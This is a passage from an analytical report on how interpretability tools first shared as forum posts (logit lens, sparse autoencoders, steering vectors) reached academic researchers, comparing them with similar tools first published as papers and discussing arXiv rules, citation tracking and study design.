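A few labelled posts have histories clear enough to date. The forums' topic page, *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, dates the first SAE report to 13 December 2022. The April 2023 update counts as labelled because Sharkey (2023) called it "very small and scrappy" in *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*.

| Post | Date | Later paper | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
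| First SAE report | 13 December 2022 | Cunningham and colleagues, mostly new authors | 9 months |
| Small SAE update | 30 April 2023 | The same paper | 5 months |
| Refusal preview | April 2024 | Arditi and colleagues | 2 months |
| Activation plateaus | July 2024 | Giglemiani and colleagues; Lee and Heimersheim (extensions) | 2 to 3 months |
| Gemma 9B circuits | 10 January 2025 | None known | None |

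When a post was followed by a paper, the paper appeared within nine months. The refusal post had the shortest lag, but its authors were already planning the paper, so that lag is weak evidence of how fast feedback can turn a rough idea into a finished one.

This is a convenience sample of posts connected with well-known tools, so it cannot show what share of interim reports become papers. People are more likely to remember a post if a paper followed, so the true share is probably lower than four in five. The two SAE posts also led to the same paper, which makes the sample smaller than it looks. A better estimate would require listing every post labelled as an interim report in one year and searching for later papers by the same authors, including those who dropped the project and never mentioned it again.

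## Barriers between the forums and academic readers

Academics can read about the Gemma 9B circuits only on a site that many of them do not visit. Until about 2023, the same was true of most interpretability research from the forums.

### Two groups studying the same models

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two groups of researchers who studied language models but had little contact with each other. One came from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text, and had been publishing analyses of neural networks since 2016. In 2018, its members held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which quickly became one of the most popular at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020, the ACL added an interpretability track to its main conference.

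The other group grew out of AI safety. Many of its members came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, because they worried that language models could become dangerous. They shared results on the forums, on Discord and Slack servers and at invitation-only workshops. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many NLP researchers did not know about these discussions, while the safety researchers may have assumed that NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested.

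In 2023 and 2024, after safety researchers began to publish at conferences, several academics complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing known methods or ignoring the ACL's literature. The timing suggests that few of these critics had seen the earlier blog posts. If the same work had gone to conferences from the start, the complaints might have come a year or two earlier, when less work had been duplicated.

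But publishing on blogs was only part of the problem. In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that work by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others failed to engage with about five years of earlier research. He was apparently referring to their paper on representation engineering. A year later, Hendrycks (the commenter Dan H) and Zou made a similar complaint about the refusal post.

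Saphra and Wiegreffe took part in this history on the academic side. Their evidence for the complaints is mostly tweets, which show that individuals were annoyed but not how many colleagues agreed. They did not survey NLP researchers or count posts, and they assigned papers to a group by the lead authors' backgrounds and contacts, so their claim about where most of the work was published is hard to check. However, they discussed the subject with people from both groups, including Belinkov, Nanda and Chris Olah. Their general account is probably right, but it doesn't establish how many months later academics took up a given tool.

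Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give a similar account, but they take it from Saphra and Wiegreffe. Their own literature search is more useful. In Web of Science, they found 960 publications from 2024 on "interpretable machine learning" and only 23 that matched both "mechanistic interpretability" (the safety researchers' name for their field) and "machine learning". They say such searches miss relevant work because some researchers do not use the term "mechanistic" and because much of the work appeared on blogs and forums, which research databases do not list. Preprints might have been missed too, since these databases mainly cover journals and conference proceedings.

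### The case for arXiv

In August 2022, Jan Brauner argued on the forums that many posts there could easily go on arXiv as well. Google Scholar would then list them, and newsletters and recommendation sites that follow arXiv would bring in more readers. The posts would also collect citations that a searcher could see. Brauner expected these citations to lead to more, because people are more likely to read a paper that others have cited, and some of those readers will cite it too. A preprint would also make it harder for someone to build a little on a post and claim the whole idea.

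Brauner did not want every LessWrong post to go on arXiv, because he thought most fell below the standard and that arXiv was most useful for work with an audience beyond LessWrong.

A former research consultant supported him. The consultant had written evidence summaries for companies and governments, and had almost always left out anything that Google Scholar and publication databases did not list. A sceptic replied that searching for an AI safety topic already leads to the forums, and that a web page is easier to browse than a PDF. That is fair for people who search for AI safety, but a linguist who wants to know what the middle layers of a model represent would probably use other search terms and might never see the logit lens post.

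The argument also reached people developing tools. In May 2023, someone linked to it in a comment under the steering post by Turner's team, and in September someone did the same under a post about training SAEs faster.

### What it costs to turn a post into a paper

Brauner thought preparing a suitable post could take less than an hour. A commenter with 28 papers on arXiv, none of them in computer science, said submitting a paper usually took under 15 minutes. Both estimates apply only to text that already reads like a paper.

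David Manheim, who had helped turn several posts into papers, gave much higher figures. One of the posts explained why people work on the mathematical foundations of AI agents. Its original author guessed that writing it had taken less than 20 hours, but had logged 89 hours converting it into a paper. Manheim had spent another 20 to 60 hours. He put the conversion's total at close to 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, and said this surprised him.

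Some of the 150 hours went into struggling with page margins and diagrams, and Manheim thought the more scholarly style added nothing of substance. But he considered much of the remaining work valuable because it produced new text, figures and citations, so the 150-hour total overstates the time spent just on academic style and formatting.

Hendrycks suggested as a rule of thumb that a post that took less than 300 hours to create probably should not go on arXiv. He warned that arXiv's moderators turn away work at the level of an undergraduate team project, and he did not want forum authors to annoy them. A 150-hour conversion adds 50% to the time spent on a 300-hour project, whereas it multiplied the time spent on the 20-hour post by more than eight. Hendrycks's rule therefore favours projects for which conversion adds relatively little time.

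But the hours spent on a tool don't reliably indicate how useful it is. The logit lens is a few lines of arithmetic, and a strict 300-hour rule might have kept it off arXiv even if nostalgebraist had wanted to submit it. Manheim also offered a counterexample, a post on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it. The post took well under 300 hours to write, although a lot of thinking had gone into it beforehand. Turning it into a paper took about another 100 hours, and other people cited the paper 57 times.

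These papers were conceptual. A paper about an interpretability tool usually needs extra experiments, so it could take longer to produce. Leech alone spent 190 hours on the activation addition paper, for example.

### The grokking post

Authors who were willing to do this work could still run into trouble, as Neel Nanda did when he tried to put a post on arXiv. The post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, which he wrote with Tom Lieberum, was one of Brauner's examples. A network "groks" when it memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, abruptly starts to get new examples right. Nanda had worked out the method that a small transformer learned for modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 is 2.

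The post already looked a lot like a paper, with an introduction and a list of contributions, and commenters thought the research was clearly good enough. Nanda printed the web page as a PDF and uploaded it to arXiv. The moderators rejected it as a "blog post", which arXiv does not accept.

Hendrycks replied that the formatting was probably a large part of the problem, and that one of arXiv's moderators had apparently thought well of the research itself. Nanda was already paying someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, the typesetting system that most computer scientists use. arXiv rejected the new version too, this time without explanation, and Nanda gave up for now. He said the experience was evidence that putting posts on arXiv was not easy, though it might still be worth the effort.

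The research later became a conference paper, which Saphra and Wiegreffe date to 2023 and cite as one of the safety researchers' first papers at academic conferences. The post came out in August 2022, at least four months earlier.

Most interested readers could read the full analysis on the forums from the first day. A Twitter thread about it went viral, and in 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote on the forums that it had circulated widely among academic interpretability researchers. The delay mainly affected people who look for research on arXiv or Google Scholar, and Nanda himself, who paid for a conversion that did not work and had no preprint for others to cite in the meantime.

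Posting first does not seem to have caused this delay. If Nanda had written a conference paper first, arXiv would probably have accepted it, but nobody could have read the analysis until the paper was finished. The post almost certainly got the research to more people sooner, though much of that was due to the viral thread, and an unknown author can't count on one.

Other authors had mixed experiences with arXiv. One hired someone to convert a series of posts about brain-like AI for arXiv, which rejected the result without giving a reason. Manheim had no trouble, even with a paper he later called "poorly researched garbage". Because arXiv's decisions were unpredictable, authors who posted on a blog could not always have published a preprint instead.

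### Reasons to stay on the forums

Some forum authors thought that writing papers was a poor use of their time. In March 2023, a researcher who mostly wrote about neuroscience and AI argued that getting results into a machine learning conference could cut the amount of research some people did by half or more. The researcher thought an author who wanted academic readers could instead write a post without the forums' jargon, which would take far less time and have a similar chance of success, since many conference papers get few readers. The researcher had also got to know neuroscientists by emailing them about their papers. One of them said that nobody else, apart from close collaborators and referees, might ever have read the paper in detail.

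Manheim disagreed. He wrote that papers mostly benefit people other than their authors, so authors who weigh only their own effort and benefit will write too few. He also worried that people who had never been through peer review could mistake duplicated or half-finished work for progress. He pointed out that few people are as proactive as this researcher, who also had a doctorate, and that newcomers without one need a more visible record.

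They agreed that a preprint gives an author much of the benefit of a paper without having to go through peer review. They disagreed mainly about how many people were making the wrong choice, and neither had data on that. The tools in the case histories are at least consistent with the argument for posts, since Alammar found the logit lens without a paper. But he already wrote about transformers, which made him unusually likely to read about it.

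Another argument was that limited reach was an advantage, because understanding models better may also help researchers make them more capable. Some people in AI safety did not want to speed that up. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) as arguing against publication, but Hobbhahn and Chan's position was milder. They wrote that publishing was clearly good as long as it did not advance capabilities more than safety, and that authors should decide case by case. They suggested sharing the riskiest work with a few trusted people and publishing low-risk work widely.

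Their concern had some basis. Two papers on making models more capable had drawn on Anthropic's study of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue repeated patterns. The papers' authors confirmed that the study was a core motivation. Hobbhahn and Chan also thought the forums had a higher share of readers who cared about safety than any other public outlet. They expected most people who came across a result at a conference or on Twitter to be more interested in capabilities.

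Fear of spreading dangerous ideas was a weak reason to avoid writing a paper about most interpretability tools. Hobbhahn and Chan considered methods for detecting things in a model, such as probing (training a small classifier on its activations), less risky than basic insights into how networks work. The logit lens is also a detection method. Anyone can read a forum post, so keeping a dangerous idea on the forums slows its spread but doesn't prevent it. Hobbhahn and Chan also consulted other researchers. Nanda opposed secrecy and thought that research that was harmful to publish was mostly not worth doing. Another expected good interpretability to bring large gains in capabilities, and wanted laboratories to set up confidential ways to share it.

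It is hard to say how much these worries affected what people published. They may have made some authors comfortable with publishing only a post, but Turner's team still released a preprint.

### Finding and citing posts

Being listed on Google Scholar was one of Brauner's main reasons for using arXiv, but Google Scholar can also list a website's pages directly. In January 2023, *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* pointed out that the forums had no easy way to cite a post. One commenter replied that a button for producing a formatted reference would be simple to add, but much less useful unless Google Scholar also listed the posts. The owner of gwern.net answered that getting them listed might not be very hard either, since he had done it for his own pages with a few hidden tags giving details such as the title, author and date.

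Google Scholar also lists some posts from the Effective Altruism Forum, a sister site of LessWrong. But according to a comment under *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts*, Scholar may show the wrong title if a page lacks the right metadata tags. On LessWrong, progress in making posts easier to cite has depended partly on volunteers. By 2022, one of the site's developers had almost finished a tool for exporting posts as PDFs that look like academic papers, but had put it aside. In a later discussion, someone who could approve changes to the site offered to accept a citation button if somebody else wrote the code. One difficulty is that some citations would have to give a username as the author's name.

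Missing citation data also affects people who already want to include forum research. In one bibliography of AI safety, 161 of the 358 web items were forum posts. One of its compilers suggested using comments and votes to find the notable posts, because Google Scholar did not collect citations for them.

Academics can cite a post by hand, as many have done with the logit lens, but less experienced authors may hesitate. In November 2024, a student asked in *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source* how to justify using several LessWrong articles in a dissertation. One answer was to cite them as blog posts, which the popular reference manager Zotero supports.

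### arXiv's newer rules

arXiv has become stricter since Brauner recommended it. The peer-review requirement for review articles and position papers, which arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), could keep out some of the long conceptual reports that Brauner also wanted to see there, though not reports on new tools.

An arXiv rule from January 2026 matters more for toolmakers. Jones (2026) reports that first-time submitters now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, whereas an email address from a university or similar institution used to be enough. Independent researchers often needed an endorsement already, so the change mainly removes an advantage that people at universities had over them.

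An arXiv endorser has to check that the paper suits the subject and that its author knows the basics, but does not have to check the results. arXiv recommends asking someone the author knows personally. That should be easy for a MATS fellow, whose mentor will often qualify, but it is harder for someone who has tried out a tool alone and knows nobody in the field.

arXiv introduced this rule to deal with a flood of low-quality and fraudulent papers, many of them machine-written. Data & Society, a research institute, reports that submissions reached a record 26,000 in September 2025 and that rejection rates have climbed sharply since 2023. Most of the surge came from new submitters, a group that includes any forum author who is trying arXiv for the first time.

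arXiv has also introduced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked machine-written text, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) describes. CERN Courier (2026) gives invented references and leftover instructions from the language model as examples of what would lead to one. The ban should not worry careful authors, but anyone who has a language model turn a post into a paper now has a strong reason to check every citation.

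The 2022 estimates of the work involved are probably out of date because of language models. These models can do much of the typesetting that took up part of Manheim's 150 hours, although authors still have to do the extra research and check it. But a new submitter can now produce something that looks like a paper in minutes, so moderators are less likely to be impressed by appearance alone.

### Shared venues

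Academics and safety researchers now meet more often. BlackboxNLP invited safety researchers to a panel in 2023, and a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had organisers from both groups. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many NLP researchers had begun to call their own work "mechanistic", partly because the label helped attract students and funding.

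Safety researchers had mostly joined general machine learning conferences and still tended to avoid the specialised NLP tracks and workshops, as Nanda conceded at the BlackboxNLP panel. One deterrent had been the ACL's preprint rules, which it changed in 2024. The contrastive activation addition paper won an ACL award that August, so at least one tool that began on the forums was recognised by the community that had complained about the newcomers.

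In late 2025, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka wrote that the clash had led to a productive dialogue, although they gave no figures on shared authors or conferences. The conference papers on SAEs, activation addition and refusal are firmer evidence of contact. Academic readers can find these papers as they would any others, but someone still has to point them to a result that exists only as a post. Anthropic's name alone is probably enough to draw their attention, as the quick academic response to the J-lens suggests.

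## Comparisons with similar tools first published as papers

If academics rarely read the forums, a tool first published in a paper should spread faster than a similar one first published in a post. The logit lens, SAEs and steering vectors each have a close counterpart that was first published as a paper. Comparing them is only a rough test, because the tools in each pair also differ in method, model and timing.

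### The logit lens and the feed-forward papers

In December 2020, four months after the logit lens post, Mor Geva and three colleagues released a preprint called *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They argued that a feed-forward layer works like a large lookup table. Each entry has a key, which detects some pattern in the text, and a value, which is a list of numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream when the pattern occurs:

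*feed-forward output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ*

Here *vᵢ* is a value and *mᵢ* is how strongly its key matches the text. In March 2022, Geva and a different group of colleagues multiplied values by the model's output matrix, *W*, to see which tokens each value promotes. Graduate students then read the top 30 tokens for a value and looked for a shared meaning.

The logit lens uses the same matrix, so the methods are closely related. Leaving normalisation aside, the lens's scores after a feed-forward layer are its scores before the layer plus the scores of the values:

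*W · (h + m₁v₁ + … + mₙvₙ) = W · h + m₁(W · v₁) + … + mₙ(W · vₙ)*

Suppose one value has a score of 2 for "dress" and its key matches the text with a strength of 3. That entry raises the lens's score for "dress" by 2 × 3 = 6. The logit lens shows that the model's prediction has changed, while Geva's method helps show which entries changed it. A researcher can also read the values without running the model on any text.

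*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to the rest of the model, including the attention weights. In one test, the researchers took the weights of a model trained to judge film reviews, translated them through the shared vocabulary and moved them into a model without that training. In 30% of cases, the combined model reached 70% accuracy on reviews without further training.

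Later papers also drew on the academic work. The February 2022 paper on ROME, a well-known method for editing facts in a model, built on Geva's idea that feed-forward layers store memories. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite both nostalgebraist and Geva's 2022 paper for the logit lens. Geva also co-wrote *Backward Lens*, which credits nostalgebraist with discovering the method, so she does not seem to have felt that the post took credit from her.

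Dar and colleagues credit nostalgebraist in a footnote with originating the residual stream view, but they cite a 2022 paper by Geva and colleagues for projecting the stream at every layer. Someone who learned about the logit lens from that passage would date it about two years too late.

The post and the papers both did well. Their methods hardly competed, since a researcher can use the lens to find an interesting layer and then Geva's method to look inside it. This comparison provides no evidence that either format slowed a tool's uptake.

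### Sparse autoencoders and an earlier dictionary

Conjecture's report on SAEs had a more awkward predecessor. In March 2021, 21 months before the report, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, rewrote the activations of BERT as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary:

*x = Φ · α + error*

Here *x* is a list of activations, each column of *Φ* is a direction, and *α* is a list of strengths, most of them zero and none negative. An SAE's decoder combines directions in the same way, but Yun and colleagues had no encoder. For each new list of activations, they found the strengths with an algorithm that improves a guess over many steps, whereas an SAE's encoder calculates them in one. They also learned a single dictionary for all of BERT's layers, while the early SAEs each covered one layer.

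Their results on a real language model were better than Conjecture's. One direction became active when "left" was a verb, as in "he left the body". A simple classifier using only that direction's strength at layer 4 identified the verb with a score of 96.5 out of 100, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT that the researchers had trained to label parts of speech. Another direction, which the researchers had not expected to find, responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as inches followed by centimetres. They built a website where readers could explore the directions.

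The paper was also easy to notice. Its four authors included Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in AI, and Bruno Olshausen, who helped introduce sparse coding in the 1990s. Synced (2021), a news site about AI, covered it within about a week and attributed it to "a Yann LeCun team". Yun and colleagues published it at a workshop that June, with public code.

Even so, later researchers often did not cite Yun's paper. The introduction to Conjecture's report cites Olshausen's 1996 work on sparse coding but not Yun's paper, which Olshausen co-wrote and which applied sparse coding to a transformer. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who wrote partly to correct this kind of oversight, cite Anthropic's article and the Cunningham paper for SAEs and omit Yun even from a list of older work on sparsity in language processing. The opening of *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*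 (2025) cites the same two works, Conjecture's report and Anthropic's article on superposition, but not Yun's paper. Cunningham and colleagues are an exception, describing their method as "building on" Conjecture's report and "similar to" Yun's. These are only a few examples, but they include both academic and safety researchers.

One independent researcher shows what might have happened if more people had noticed. credwood, in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability*, called Yun's paper, code and website the most promising work in the field so far. credwood wrote this after Anthropic's superposition article but before its results on a language model, so at least 18 months after Yun's preprint. credwood had begun adapting the code for GPT-style models but couldn't afford to train a dictionary. Yun's team had needed about two days on one graphics card. A training run by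 the Cunningham team took less than an hour. (The comparison is loose, because the cards differed and Yun's dictionary covered half of BERT's layers.)

SAEs most likely did better than Yun's earlier work because few people in 2021 were looking for such a method. Yun's team offered a visualisation tool that might reveal new linguistic patterns. By December 2022, Anthropic had argued that superposition was a central obstacle to understanding models, and Conjecture presented SAEs as a way around it. Conjecture also tested its method on artificial data with known features, so it could check whether the method found the right ones, which examples from BERT could not show. Neither famous authors nor released code explains the difference. Yun's code was public, while Conjecture's was proprietary, according to *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*.

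The SAE post therefore succeeded partly because it answered a question people had just started asking. A paper could have made the same argument, but probably not within three months of Anthropic's article. The forum authors might also have progressed faster if they had known about Yun's paper, which already contained readable features from a real language model. A referee who worked in language processing could well have pointed them to it.

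### Steering with prompts and steering by optimisation

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, described their method a year before Turner's team posted theirs. They called the added directions "steering vectors", the name that researchers still use. Their first aim was to make the smallest GPT-2 write a given sentence word for word. They began with random numbers, *z*, added them to the model's activations and adjusted them until the sentence became as likely as possible:

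*z = the vector that maximises log p(x₁ | z) + log p(x₂ | x₁, z) + …*

Here *x₁*, *x₂* and so on are the tokens of the sentence. This worked almost perfectly when they added the vector in the middle of the 12-layer model. They scored how closely the output matched the sentence on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding the vector to layer 6 at the first token alone scored 99.8. Adding it to the embeddings, before any layer had processed them, scored only 34, even at every token. Turner's team also got little effect from adding vectors to the embeddings.

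Subramani and colleagues then tried to change a sentence's tone. They found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. Applied at a high enough strength, the difference changed a description of bland desserts into one of tasty desserts, though higher strengths often made the model repeat itself. The subtraction closely resembles contrastive activation addition, which came out 19 months later, but the vectors were much harder to make. The researchers had to run a separate optimisation for each of the 200 reviews and for every new sentence they wanted to rewrite. Turner's team needed only two runs of the model to make a vector they could add to any prompt.

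Turner and colleagues cite the earlier paper in the abstract of their preprint and use a table to show how the methods differ. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite both works as sources for steering vectors. But most people who took up steering made their vectors from prompts. Some later returned to optimisation when they couldn't write suitable prompts, for example because a model misbehaved only on inputs nobody had identified.

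Both teams released code, and Subramani and colleagues published in the proceedings of a major language conference, so neither code nor academic standing explains the difference. Turner's team used a simpler method, which probably explains most of it. They also used a model about 13 times larger, which could produce more convincing text, and posted six months after the launch of ChatGPT, when far more people were interested in controlling language models.

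A better match for the steering post is inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues released as a preprint in June 2023, less than a month after the post. It makes a model more truthful by shifting the activations of a few attention heads in directions associated with true answers. It needs labelled examples but no optimisation for each sentence, and the researchers tested it on Llama, which was new at the time. Later papers on steering often cite it together with Turner's work. The two tools came out at about the same time and required similar effort, and the one first published as a paper seems to have done about as well as the one in the post.

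### Uptake over the same period

The table compares notable uses by outsiders in the two years after each tool first appeared. It leaves out many smaller uses.

| Forum tool | Similar papers | Use of the forum tool within two years | Use of the papers within two years | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, August 2020 | Geva and colleagues, December 2020 and March 2022; Dar and colleagues, September 2022 | Alammar's article and the Ecco library; a few forum posts | ROME, based on the 2020 paper | Little difference |
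| SAEs, December 2022 | Yun and colleagues, March 2021 | Several replications; the Cunningham paper; Anthropic's articles; many variants in 2024 | Press coverage; perhaps credwood's adaptation | Interest in superposition, a cheaper method and Anthropic's backing |
| Activation addition, May 2023 | Subramani and colleagues, May 2022 | Versions for other models; Google DeepMind's SAE study; contrastive activation addition, with one shared author | Mainly citations as earlier work | A simpler method, a larger model and better timing |

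The forum tools look much stronger in two of the three rows, but the timing favoured them. The two years after the SAE and steering posts fall mostly in 2023 and 2024, when the field was growing quickly. For Yun's paper, the two years ended in March 2023, before most of that growth. The gap nearly disappears in the logit lens row, where the first paper followed the post by only four months.

The 2020 BERT paper that used almost the same technique as the logit lens is an exception. It came out only months before the logit lens post but received much less attention, so growth in the field can't explain the difference. The post's focus on GPT, its memorable name and its browser notebook are more likely explanations.

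### Papers that spread quickly

Activation patching shows that forum researchers can adopt a tool from a paper without much delay. Its use in neural networks goes back to 2020 papers by Jesse Vig and colleagues and by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. Vig's team studied gender bias in GPT-2, which tends to favour "she" over "he" after "The nurse said that". The team ran a second prompt with "man" instead of "nurse", copied one component's activations from that run into the first, and measured how much the balance between the pronouns shifted. A large shift meant the component helped carry information about gender.

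In February 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a variation in the ROME paper. They disturbed the name of a subject, such as the Space Needle, until the model could no longer say that it was in Seattle. Then they restored the original activations at one place at a time:

*effect = p(restored) − p(disturbed)*

To use invented numbers, suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 60% normally and 5% after the disturbance, and that restoring one activation brings it back to 38%. The effect is 33 percentage points, or 60% of the 55-point drop. The researchers used the results to decide where to edit the model, and could make it answer as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

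Before the end of 2022, Neel Nanda, the forum community's best-known teacher, had included activation patching in his popular guide for safety-minded newcomers. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that he counted the technique as mechanistic interpretability but did not count the ROME paper itself. The community had therefore adopted the tool within ten months of the paper's publication. That was quick, but slower than the uptake of the logit lens, which Alammar had added to Ecco in less than five months.

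Patching spread more slowly before ROME. Nearly two years passed between Vig's preprint and Meng's, and the guide then credited Meng's. Papers can evidently lose credit to a successor, much as Conjecture's SAE report did after Anthropic published a larger and more striking version. Cunningham and colleagues did cite Vig's paper when they used patching in 2023.

The two patching papers also shared an author, Yonatan Belinkov. Sharkey co-wrote both the SAE report and the Cunningham paper, and Turner co-wrote both the activation addition work and its prize-winning successor. People who carry a method from one project to the next may matter more for uptake than where they first publish it, although authors are also more likely to keep working on a promising method.

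Representation engineering spread even faster. Andy Zou and colleagues released their preprint in October 2023. They gave a model contrasting prompts about a concept such as honesty, found the direction along which its activations differed most, and used that direction both to detect the concept and to steer the model. Within seven months, the paper was so well known that omitting it from the refusal post started an argument, and many researchers now use "representation engineering" almost as another word for steering.

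The paper had a large team, public code and the support of the Center for AI Safety, a well-known research organisation. It also came five months after Turner's post, which may have prepared some readers for it. Its success therefore does not show that a paper works better than a post, but it is strong evidence that the forums are not the only quick way to reach safety researchers.

### The posts that nobody studies

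All these comparisons start from tools that people already know. The logit lens, SAEs and steering vectors attract attention because they succeeded, while posts proposing methods that nobody used are mostly forgotten and may even have been deleted.

Looking only at popular tools can hide a large difference between blogs and papers. Suppose researchers propose 400 tools in blog posts and 200 in papers, and ten from each group become popular. A historian who studies only those 20 tools will think the two routes were equally successful, although a tool proposed in a paper was twice as likely to become popular (5% compared with 2.5%).

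The choice of papers also biases the comparison. Yun's and Subramani's papers are in the table because they resemble forum tools that later became famous. If Yun's dictionary method had spread widely in 2021, Conjecture would probably have started from it, and the history of SAEs would begin with a paper. Searching for earlier work that resembles a successful post therefore tends to turn up papers that had less success. Activation patching and representation engineering bias the comparison in the other direction, because they were chosen as examples of papers that did well.

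A fair study would choose tools before looking at how widely they were adopted. A researcher could collect every forum post and preprint from, say, 2020 to 2022 that describes a reusable way to read or change a model's activations. Two people who don't know the field's later history could then decide which ones qualify, using copies with authors' names, votes and citation counts removed. The sample would have to include posts with no comments and papers with no citations.

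The researcher would then sort the tools by where they first appeared, keeping posts that later became papers in the post group, because otherwise the most successful posts would count as papers. Ideally, the researcher would compare tools released within the same few months that need similar computing power, come from similarly well-known authors and have code of similar quality. The researcher should measure uptake at fixed times after release, such as one, two and three years, and count use in software and mentions by name as well as citations.

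If 5% of tools succeed by one route and 10% by the other, such a study would need about 435 tools in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The forums probably did not produce that many interpretability tools before 2023. Counting each tool's outside users, instead of classifying it as a success or a failure, would make better use of a smaller sample.

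MATS projects might offer a more practical comparison, because fellows in the same cohort have similar amounts of time and support. But fellows probably write papers about their better results, which would make papers look more effective than they are. An experiment could avoid this bias. Authors with both a post and a preprint ready could toss a coin to decide which to release first and release the other three months later. They would have to accept the delay, but even a few dozen such pairs would give better evidence about early uptake than the famous cases can.

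## Counts of citations and software use, and studies of early release

Citation counts are hard to use for comparing tools that began as posts with tools that began as papers, because neither the logit lens post nor the first SAE report appears to have a reliable total. At least ten papers cite the logit lens post, *interpreting GPT*, from the Ecco paper in 2021 to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* in August 2026. At least three papers or laboratory articles cite Conjecture's SAE report. The true numbers are probably much higher.

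Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar keep citation totals for the papers that followed blog posts. But comparing one of those totals with a hand count for a post would mostly show which work is indexed.

### What citation counts miss

A citation index counts citations by matching references to its own entries, so it has no count for a work without an entry. When one user of the Effective Altruism Forum checked, Google Scholar listed only about 48 links from the whole site. Another user thought Scholar had found these posts because academics had cited them. If so, a post gets an entry only after academics have cited it, and its first academic readers must find it some other way.

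Papers can lose citations too, because an index may treat two versions of a paper as separate works. The SAE paper by Cunningham and colleagues lists Hoagy Cunningham first on arXiv but Robert Huben first in the ICLR proceedings, so some later papers will cite "Cunningham et al., 2023" and others "Huben et al., 2024". Turner's steering preprint has had two titles, which can cause the same problem.

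Some users cite a later work instead of the original. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* credits "nostalgebraist, 2020" for the logit lens, but a researcher who uses the trained version may cite only the Tuned Lens paper. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) released a toolkit that extends the lens to newer models, giving users another paper they could cite. These citations are evidence that nostalgebraist's idea spread, but a count of citations to the original post omits them.

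Counting citations of posts is possible but takes more effort. Arrebola (2017), in *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?*, searched Scopus, a large index of academic work, and found more than 800 journal articles and books that cited the London School of Economics' blogs. Some academics cited a post even though a journal article existed, for example because the post gave more detail. One explained that a project's findings were coming out slowly in journals, and that a post was the only way to read them.

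These blogs have editors and a famous university's name, and over 80% of the works citing them were in the social sciences. Individual posts still seldom had many citations. One of Arrebola's examples of a repeatedly cited post, from 2011, had six citations by 2017. The logit lens post has at least ten after about the same length of time, although that count includes preprints. Interpretability researchers are evidently willing to cite a post they find useful.

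A search like Arrebola's should be unusually easy for the logit lens because "nostalgebraist" is a rare word. A full-text search would also catch credits in footnotes, which reference lists leave out.

Another option is to give posts DOIs, the permanent identifiers that journals give their articles. Rogue Scholar, an archive of science blogs, does this. According to TagTeam's *Rogue Scholar citation tracking launches to production* (2025), the identifiers let the archive track citations of blog posts by the usual academic methods. A similar service for the forums would help track future citations, but it wouldn't recover old ones that contain only a web address.

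### How much research is on the forums

If most of the field's research were on the forums, academic indexes would miss much of it. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 texts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv for *Understanding AI alignment research*, or about three forum texts for every paper.

This ratio depends heavily on how the researchers chose the papers. They extended a collection from 2020 and noticed that the number of arXiv papers in it fell sharply after 2019. Suspecting they had missed some, they trained a classifier to recognise alignment research and ran it on arXiv's AI section. It picked out 4,621 papers, more than twice the forum's total.

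The second figure is probably too high, because some of the 4,621 papers are likely to be ordinary AI research. In tests on papers with known labels, the classifier ranked an alignment paper above a related AI paper about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The forum total is also flawed, because it includes posts that only announce a paper. The study shows that a lot of alignment research was on the forum, but not that most of it was.

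Kirchner and colleagues also found that theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. Interpretability tools are applied work, so those that began as posts may have been exceptions. The finding does not necessarily contradict Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of interpretability research, because Kirchner and colleagues covered alignment research as a whole.

Forum texts also tended to have one author or a small team, while some arXiv papers had more than 60 authors. (Until 2019, not every forum user could list co-authors.) With fewer authors, there are fewer people to use the method in their next project, which seems to have mattered for both SAEs and steering vectors.

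For a 2026 count, a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. It classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers, and 657 of those were about interpretability, the largest topic. The count leaves out blog posts, preprints and reports, which its compilers say make up much of the field's work, so it can't be used to measure what share of the research appeared only in posts.

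Raw citation totals can be misleading when used to compare tools released in different years. These conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 370 in 2024, so at these conferences alone, a tool released in 2024 had nearly eight times as many safety papers that could cite it in its first year as one released in 2022.

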